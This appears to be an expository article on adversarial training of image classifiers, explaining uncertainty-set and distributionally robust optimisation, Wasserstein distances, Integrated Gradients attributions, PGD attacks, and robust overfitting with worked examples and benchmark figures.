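# Uncertainty-set and distributionally robust optimisation in adversarial training, and their link to robust attributions

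## Adversarial examples, worst-case training and attribution maps

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, hostile changes to its data do little harm. During training, a simulated adversary alters the data within set limits to make the model's errors as large as possible, and the training procedure adjusts the model to keep those errors small. The result depends a good deal on the limits, and robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, supplies two ways of setting them. The uncertainty-set approach lets each data point move within its own small neighbourhood, while the distributional approach lets the whole data distribution move within a budget that all the points share. Since 2019, researchers have also applied both approaches to attribution maps, which score each feature of an input by its contribution to the model's output.

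### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. It predicts the label with the highest probability. The function has adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. A loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

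Write $z = (x, y)$ for a data point and $P$ for the distribution that produces the data. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest expected loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

$P$ is unknown, so in practice training uses the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each training example, and the expectation becomes an average over those examples.

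A classifier can have a very low average loss and still fail badly right next to the points on which it succeeds. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who worked with GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and a photograph of a panda. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, kept only the sign of each entry, and added a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of that pattern to the photograph:

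$$x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.007.$$

A change of 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and a viewer cannot see it. The figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows that GoogLeNet labelled the original image "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the added pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence. If the confidences are class probabilities, the loss on the true label rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96.

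Goodfellow and colleagues also applied the fast gradient sign method, the one-step method behind the panda example, to the handwritten digits of MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test digits. A stronger maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Their explanation is that these models are too linear. Take a linear score $w^\top x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. If no input may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the most harmful change moves every input by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each input stays the same. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon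 = 0.007$ the score shifts by about 10.5. If the score is measured in log-odds, that raises a label's probability from 0.1% to about 97%. The calculation proves that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, but not that it is the main cause in deep networks. The evidence for that further claim was that a method built on a linear approximation worked so well.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect by comparison. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and in the example above (with all weights of equal magnitude) the typical shift is about 0.03. Training on noise also helps very little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with $\varepsilon$ added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, and the error on adversarial examples was 86.2%, hardly better than the 89.4% of a network with no such training. Training with uniform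 noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ gave 90.4%. Training on an equal mix of clean digits and fresh adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. That test used the same one-step attack as the training, which is weaker than later attacks such as projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps. Even so, the comparison with noise shows that a model that does well on average over small changes may have no protection against the worst one.

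### Deciding against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that their adversarial training procedure amounts to minimising the worst-case error when an adversary perturbs the data. Robust optimisation applies the same aim to decisions of every kind, choosing the one that does best against the worst data the modeller allows.

The principle goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who from 1939 onwards developed the maximin rule, which chooses the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey later work in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In 1973 Soyster proposed optimisation problems that describe uncertain data by a set of possible values, without probabilities. The idea received little attention until the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, El Ghaoui and his co-workers, and others developed it into a field, which Ben-Tal, El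 Ghaoui and Nemirovski reviewed in a 2009 book. The distributional form began earlier, with Scarf (1958), who studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand and orders stock for the worst distribution that matches them. Delage and Ye (2010) also allowed for errors in the mean and covariance, and showed how to use a sample to size the set of distributions so that it contains the true one with any desired confidence.

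To see how the approaches differ, suppose a baker must choose between baking 50 and 100 loaves, and demand will be either 50 or 100. Each loaf costs 1 to bake and sells for 3. Baking 50 earns a profit of 100 at either level of demand. Baking 100 earns 200 if demand is high and 50 if it is low.

- If the baker knows that high demand has probability 0.5, baking 100 earns 125 on average and is the better choice.
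- If the baker guards against the worst demand, baking 100 can earn as little as 50, so 50 loaves is the better choice.
- If the baker knows only that the probability of high demand lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst such probability is 0.4. Baking 100 still earns 110 on average, and it wins again. Widen the range to 0.2–0.8 and the worst average falls to 80, which brings the baker back to 50 loaves.

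In machine learning, the decision is the choice of parameters $\theta$ and the outcome is a loss, so the worst case is the largest loss, which the modeller minimises. The table gives the two generic problems, where "max" means the least upper bound if no maximum exists.

| | Robust optimisation | Distributionally robust optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| What may vary | The data $z$, within an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ | The distribution $Q$ of the data, within an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ |
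| In words | Choose $\theta$ to make the largest loss over $\mathcal{U}$ as small as possible | Choose $\theta$ to make the largest expected loss over $\mathcal{P}$ as small as possible |
| In symbols | $\min_\theta \max_{z \in \mathcal{U}} \ell(\theta; z)$ | $\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)]$ |

In adversarial training, the uncertainty set usually surrounds a nominal point, the observed data point before any worst-case change. An ambiguity set also needs a reference object to surround.

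### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

Ambiguity sets like Scarf's fix a few moments. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so such a set always includes some that ample past data would rule out. More recent work mostly uses the set of all distributions within a certain distance of a reference distribution, typically the empirical one. The most useful distance for adversarial training is the Wasserstein distance, which measures the work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of earth.

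Suppose pile $P$ has a quarter of its mass at each of the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and pile $Q$ has a quarter at each of 0, 1, 2 and 5. A plan for turning $P$ into $Q$ specifies how much mass goes from each starting point to each destination. Such a plan is a coupling, which is a joint distribution of two variables with marginals $P$ and $Q$. The marginal conditions mean that the plan accounts for all the mass at each point of $P$ and delivers the right amount to each point of $Q$.

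One of the many possible couplings spreads the mass from every starting point evenly over all four destinations, which moves it an average distance of 1.75. A better one leaves the first three quarters of the mass in place and moves the last quarter from 3 to 5, for an average of 0.5. No coupling can do better, because the mean of $Q$ exceeds the mean of $P$ by 0.5 and the average distance moved can't be less than that difference.

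The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the score of the best coupling, where the score averages the $p$-th power of the distance moved and then takes the $p$-th root:

$$W_p(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P, Q)} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{(z, z') \sim \pi}\,[d(z, z')^p] \Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $\Pi(P, Q)$ is the set of all couplings of $P$ and $Q$, and $d$ is a distance between points. For order infinity, the score is the largest single move that the plan makes, with moves of zero mass left out:

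$$W_\infty(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P, Q)} \; \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z, z') \sim \pi} \; d(z, z').$$

For comparison, a third pile $R$ has a quarter of its mass at each of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so turning $P$ into $R$ moves every part of $P$ by half a unit.

| From $P$ to | Moves in the best plan | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ = {0, 1, 2, 5} | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
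| $R$ = {0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5} | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For order 2, the squared moves from $P$ to $Q$ are 0, 0, 0 and 4. Their average is 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{1} = 1$. For order infinity, the distance is the longest move, which is 2 because the quarter that ends at 5 must come from 3 or further away. Order 1 puts $Q$ and $R$ at the same distance from $P$, since the total work is the same. The higher the order, the more weight one long move has relative to many short ones.

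More generally, moving a data point from $z$ to $z'$ has a transport cost $c(z, z')$, and the optimal coupling is the one with the smallest expected cost. With $c = d^p$, this smallest expected cost is the $p$-th power of $W_p$. Other costs give other distances, some of them badly suited to adversarial examples. Kuhn and colleagues show that a cost of 1 for any move, however short, yields the total variation distance, which is the share of the mass that has to move. The total variation distance from $P$ is 0.25 for $Q$ and 1, the maximum, for $R$. An invisible change to every image in a data set would likewise give a total variation distance of 1, although the Wasserstein distance would be small.

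### Attribution maps and Integrated Gradients

An attribution map gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a score for its contribution to a classifier's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline $x'$, a second input that represents the absence of whatever the model responds to. For images, the baseline is often all black. If $F$ is the output of interest, such as the probability of one label, the attribution for an input $x$ is a vector with one entry for each feature of $x$.

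The gradient of $F$ at $x$, an obvious candidate for the attribution, can be zero even for a feature that determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

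Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the one-variable example the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplied by the distance of 2, it gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. This agreement is general. By the chain rule, the rate at which $F$ changes along the path is the sum over features of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F / \partial x_i$, and integrating that rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change. So, for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere in the sense that ordinary networks satisfy,

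$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property is the completeness axiom. It means that each attribution can be read as a positive or negative share of the change in output, and that the shares sum to the whole change. Completeness holds between any two inputs, so $x'$ need not be a black image or any other neutral input.

For a case with two features, take $F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. The path consists of the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The first coordinate is the smaller one all the way along, so the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 1 and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 0. Hence

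$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0) \times 1 = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (3 - 0) \times 0 = 0,$$

and the sum is 1, which equals $\min(1, 3) - \min(0, 0)$. All the credit goes to $x_1$, the feature that holds the output down.

The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all orders, instead gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods and call a preference between them somewhat subjective. They do prove that IG is the only method integrating gradients along a single path that always gives equal credit to features with identical roles and identical values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a map is meaningful only together with its baseline and the other choices behind it.

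Even with all those choices fixed, a small change in the input can completely change an attribution map. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the same calculation gives attributions of $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1, 1.01)$. Raising the first feature by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 gives the input $(1.01, 1)$. The output is still 1, but the second feature is now the smaller one, so it gets all the credit and the attributions become $(0, 1)$. Trained networks have the same weakness. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary attribution maps with negligible changes to the prediction.

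A worst-case problem needs a set of allowed changes and a quantity for the adversary to maximise. When that quantity is the loss, the goal is prediction robustness, the stability of the predicted label under small input changes. The adversary can instead maximise a measure of how far the attribution map moves, using the same uncertainty sets and ambiguity sets. The goal is then attribution robustness, the stability of the map under small input changes that keep the predicted label.

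## A worst case for each data point

For prediction robustness the adversary maximises the loss, and the most direct way to limit it is to give every nominal point an uncertainty set of its own. Let $N(x, \varepsilon)$ be the set of inputs that may replace $x$, usually all those within distance $\varepsilon$ of it in some norm. With training examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, adversarial training solves

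$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{x' \in N(x_i, \varepsilon)} \ell(\theta; x', y_i).$$

The inner maximisation searches for the worst replacement for each example while $\theta$ is fixed, and the outer minimisation then adjusts $\theta$. Because the maximum is inside the average, the adversary is pointwise. Each example has its own limit on how much it can be changed, and changing one less doesn't let the adversary change another more. The adversary can also replace every example with its worst case at the same time.

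The formula keeps the label $y_i$ when it replaces the input, which makes sense only if no input in the set really belongs to another class. It also uses the same radius for every example, although some examples lie much closer to a neighbouring class than others.

The choice of norm also involves assumptions. The infinity norm measures the largest change to any single feature, so the adversary may change every pixel by $\varepsilon$ at once. The 2-norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Two common limits are 8/255 in the infinity norm and 0.5 in the 2-norm. The infinity-norm set allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, while the 2-norm set allows a single number to change by 0.5, about sixteen times 8/255, so neither set contains the other.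 Both can exclude the same photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, a change that a viewer would hardly notice.

### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly. Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the classifier predicts the sign of $\langle w, x \rangle$, and the loss is $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$ for some non-decreasing function $g$. The margin, $y\langle w, x\rangle$, is positive when the prediction is correct.

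Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the margin by $y\langle w, \delta\rangle$. As in the linear scores of Goodfellow and colleagues, the most harmful change moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$, here with $\delta_j = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, or $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The loss is highest where the margin is lowest, and therefore

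$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g\big(-y\langle w, x + \delta\rangle\big) = g\big(-y\langle w, x\rangle + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

A 2-norm ball gives the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ instead of $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and a 1-norm ball gives $\varepsilon$ times the largest $|w_j|$. In general, the penalty uses the dual of the norm that limits the adversary.

For the logistic loss, $g(t) = \log(1 + e^t)$. With $w = (2, -1)$, $x = (1, 0.5)$, $y = +1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the margin is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and the loss is 0.201. The adversary can reduce the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ by moving the input to $(0.9, 0.6)$, where the margin is 1.2 and the loss is 0.263.

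The penalty resembles 1-norm regularisation, in which the modeller adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the training loss to keep the weights small. But here it sits inside $g$, so its effect depends on the example. If the same input has the label $-1$, the margin falls from $-1.5$ to $-1.8$ and the loss rises from 1.701 to 1.953, about four times the rise for the correctly classified example. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* that the worst-case logistic loss is still a convex function of the weights. A solver can therefore find the best robust classifier without getting stuck in a local minimum.

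Ordinary regularisation corresponds exactly to a different adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$. They gave the adversary one budget $c$ for the whole training set, so that the sizes of all the moves may add up to at most $c$. If no linear classifier separates the two classes in the training data, then for every $w$ (and with an intercept $b$ allowed)

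$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le c} \; \sum_{i} \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i(\langle w, x_i + \delta_i\rangle + b)\big) = c\,\|w\|_1 + \sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b)\big).$$

The proof uses the fact that some example is always misclassified. On that example, the hinge loss rises by one for each unit the margin falls, so using the whole budget there adds $c\|w\|_1$. No other allocation of the budget can add more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than that. The result also holds for other norms, with the dual norm in the penalty.

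Suppose three training examples have margins of 1.5, 0.5 and $-0.5$ under $w = (2, -1)$:

| Limit on the adversary (infinity norm) | Hinge losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No moves | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Each example may move by 0.1 | 0, 0.8, 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Moves may add up to 0.3 | 0, 0.5, 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Each example may move by 0.3 | 0.4, 1.4, 2.4 | 4.2 |

The pointwise adversary with limit 0.1 gains nothing by moving the first example, which stays above a margin of 1. The adversary with a shared budget of 0.3 uses all of it on the third. The last row is the smallest pointwise problem that covers every perturbation the shared budget allows, and its extra loss grows with the number of examples. Xu and colleagues therefore consider pointwise sets too conservative for noise, which rarely pushes every example in its most harmful direction. But pointwise sets are the right description of an attacker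 who can alter each input separately.

A modeller can also combine the two kinds of penalty by regularising a classifier during adversarial training. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues analysed this case for high-dimensional binary classification in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. They found that when data are scarce, the choice of regularisation norm matters more as the perturbations grow.

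### Projected gradient descent

A deep network has no such formula. Its loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks inside the uncertainty set, so training has to search for a high one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built their method around this search in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the min-max problem with an expectation over the data distribution and called it a saddle-point problem. An attack is then a method for the inner maximisation, and adversarial training is a method for the outer minimisation. If the worst-case loss is small enough at every point, no permitted attack can succeed, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

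Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), extends the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues to many small steps. It works as follows for an infinity-norm ball.

1. Start from a random point in $N(x, \varepsilon)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and move every feature by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. If a feature is now more than $\varepsilon$ away from its nominal value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
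4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{N(x, \varepsilon)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they trained with $\varepsilon = 8$ and 7 steps of size 2, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

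A one-feature example shows why PGD takes small steps from a random start. Suppose the feature may move by any $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1, and the move changes the loss by $\delta - 3\delta^3$. At $\delta = 0$ the slope is positive, so the fast gradient sign method jumps to $\delta = 1$, which lowers the loss by 2. Small steps from the nominal point stop near $\delta = 1/3$, which raises the loss by 0.22. The worst case is $\delta = -1$, which raises the loss by 2, and PGD reaches it only from a starting point below $-1/3$. A random start lies there one time in three, and twenty random starts would all miss that region about 0.03% of the time.

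Real networks have thousands of features, and nobody can list all the peaks in their loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 examples. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD finds. They acknowledged that a much higher, isolated peak could still exist.

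### The gradient of a worst case

Once PGD has found a bad input $x^*$, training has to adjust the parameters. The quantity to reduce is the worst-case loss at the example,

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \ell(\theta; x', y),$$

and its gradient looks awkward, since a change in $\theta$ also changes which input is worst. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, says that training can ignore the second effect. If the uncertainty set is compact, the loss is differentiable in $\theta$ with a gradient that is continuous in $\theta$ and $x'$ together, and $x^*$ is the only maximiser, then

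$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x^*, y).$$

The linear example confirms this. At the fixed input $(0.9, 0.6)$, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to $w$ is $-0.231 \times (0.9, 0.6) = (-0.208, -0.139)$. Differentiating the closed form gives $-0.231 \times (1 - 0.1,\; 0.5 + 0.1)$, which is the same vector. So in practice, adversarial training replaces each example in a batch with the output of PGD and takes an ordinary gradient step on the result.

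Neural networks violate all the conditions except compactness. Many use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, which training will never hit exactly. PGD also finds local maxima rather than the global one. To address this, they consider a smaller uncertainty set on which the local maximum is the global one, so that the step at least works against a weaker adversary. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for losses with kinks, but it still needs a true maximiser, and a wrong one can produce a gradient of zero, which stops training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the search is inexact, and relies on good results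 in practice.

The condition that there is only one maximiser is a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser reduces the worst-case loss if that gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate.

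For example, suppose two inputs tie for the highest loss, and small changes $a$ and $b$ in two parameters alter their losses by $a + 2b$ and $a - 2b$. The gradient at the first input is $(1, 2)$. A step of size $\eta$ against it sets $a = -\eta$ and $b = -2\eta$. The first loss falls by $5\eta$, but the second rises by $3\eta$, so the worst-case loss rises too. A step against the average of the two gradients, $(1, 0)$, would have lowered both losses by $\eta$. The corollary's proof shows only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. Where the worst-case loss has a kink, this doesn't imply that it falls in the opposite direction.

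Exact ties may be rare in a large network, but PGD finds many distant peaks with nearly equal losses, and a step of ordinary size could well have the same effect at these near-ties. The similar losses suggest that the inner search is reliable, but they also give some reason to doubt the outer step.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, which keeps several adversarial examples for each input. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as finding the best weighted combination of these examples' gradients. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, a common rescaling of each layer's values, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

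Alternating between attack and defence can fail even for a linear classifier. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove that training may never converge when each side in turn makes its best reply to the other. Suppose a weak feature equals $0.05y$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Against a positive weight, the adversary shifts the feature to $-0.05y$, and the best reply is a negative weight. The adversary then shifts it to $0.15y$, which makes a positive weight best again. A weight of zero would end the cycle, but the best replies never lead to it. Small gradient steps behave differently from full best replies, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training must cycle.

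### Accuracy then and now

Mądry and colleagues judged the method by its results. An ordinary convolutional network classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly, and 6.4% after a one-step attack with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. After PGD training the same architecture scored 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under the one-step attack and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. CIFAR-10 was harder. Their wide residual network gave these accuracies at $\varepsilon = 8$:

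| Training data | Clean images | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step adversarial examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows a network trained against the one-step attack, which did better on one-step adversarial examples than on clean images but had no resistance to PGD. The one-step attack generates such a narrow range of examples that the network can learn to recognise them. Network size also mattered. A version a tenth as wide reached 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under 20-step PGD, and very small MNIST networks trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image.

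These figures date from 2017. Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack to compare image classifiers. It is a fixed set of four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists: two versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label, and one that needs no gradients. In April 2026 RobustBench, a public leaderboard of the results, listed the network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.04% robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, at 8/255. The leading network, which Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, had 93.68% and 73.71%. An ordinary network had 94.78% and 0.0%. RobustBench's best network on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with a hundred classes, reached 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

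Progress on the CIFAR-10 list seems to have slowed. None of its entries is newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues first. The list includes only networks that people submit, so newer ones may do better. Even after eight years of work, the best listed network misclassifies more than a quarter of images under changes that most people would barely see.

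Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images, and papers on new defences rarely measure by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. On CIFAR-10 with the infinity norm, the robust networks scored on average 7.6 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, or 14.0 when only networks with exactly the same architecture were compared. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, against 99.50% for the best ordinary network.

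### Attacks that miss the worst case

The loss on any input that an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. For example, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against an attack with 7 steps and 45.8% against one with 20.

A defence can look robust merely because it makes adversarial examples harder to find. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator to finished networks that removes small deviations of internal features from their mean. Applied to the CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, it raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 76.36% to 78.21%. RobustBench also reports a rise under AutoAttack, from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the operator blocks gradients, and an attack that computes them using a smooth substitute for the operator lowers accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the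 original network. Bunzel, who ranks by the AutoAttack figure alone, names the MeanSparse network as the most robust. Another leaderboard entry adds a differential-equation block to an existing robust network, and its accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker also tried adversarial examples made on the network without the block.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof that no input in the set changes the prediction. One small convolutional network on RobustBench, with a clean accuracy of 44.73%, has such a proof for 32.24% of test images. It scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. RobustBench lists no comparable proof for the most accurate robust networks, so their scores are only upper bounds from the strongest attacks so far.

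### The wrong set

Even a perfect search would find only the worst case within the chosen uncertainty set, and changing the set's radius alone can greatly change the measured accuracy. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained with 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10 had an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, compared with 10% for random guessing.

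The min-max problem stops making sense when the radius is large enough for the adversary to make the fixed label false. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ on pixels between 0 and 1. An adversary that can change every pixel by 0.5 or more can turn any image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label. A low worst-case loss is then impossible for any network. The earlier claim seemed to hold only because its evaluation used the one-step attack.

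An uncertainty set that is too small or the wrong shape leaves the model open to other attacks. Adversarial training works best against the kind of perturbation used in training, according to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against 9 kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Worst-case robustness over all of these attacks was below random guessing. The test is severe because some of the attacks are strong, but real attackers are not limited to perturbations within an infinity-norm ball.

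### Robust overfitting

The min-max problem places uncertainty sets around the training examples, but the attacks that matter are on new inputs. In ordinary deep learning, the difference between training examples and new inputs causes surprisingly little trouble, and practitioners often train for as long as they can. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the worst-case loss rises on the test set while it keeps falling on the training set, which they called robust overfitting.

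They measured robust test error, the share of test images that a network gets wrong under a PGD attack, throughout training. In their repetition of the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, it fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate and then climbed to 51.4% by the end. The same thing happened on every data set they tried:

| Data set | Norm and radius | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end of training |
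|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | Infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 2-norm, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The lowest errors slightly understate the true error, because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the best checkpoint. This bias can hardly explain differences of 8 or 20 points.

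The finding changed how people interpreted earlier progress. TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like an advance on plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues matched it by stopping plain PGD training early. When they let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They also tried penalties on the weights, several kinds of data augmentation and smoother learning-rate schedules, but none of these beat early stopping on its own. Adding unlabelled images did better at selected points in training, but its results varied a lot between them.

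More data seems to help. The early-stopped WideResNet-34-20 of Rice and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 53.42% on RobustBench, while a smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images has 67.31%. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. These networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) show in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that, for a class of visible perturbations, adversarial training may lower robust accuracy on new inputs when the sample is small, although it helps once the sample is large enough.

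A proof by Xu and colleagues suggests why so much data is needed. They match each test point with a training point of the same label within distance $c$, and treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. As the sample grows, the share of test points with a match tends to 1. The proof divides the input space into small cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of features. For images with 3,072 features, no realistic sample comes close to filling the cells, so this kind of proof gives no useful guarantee about new images.

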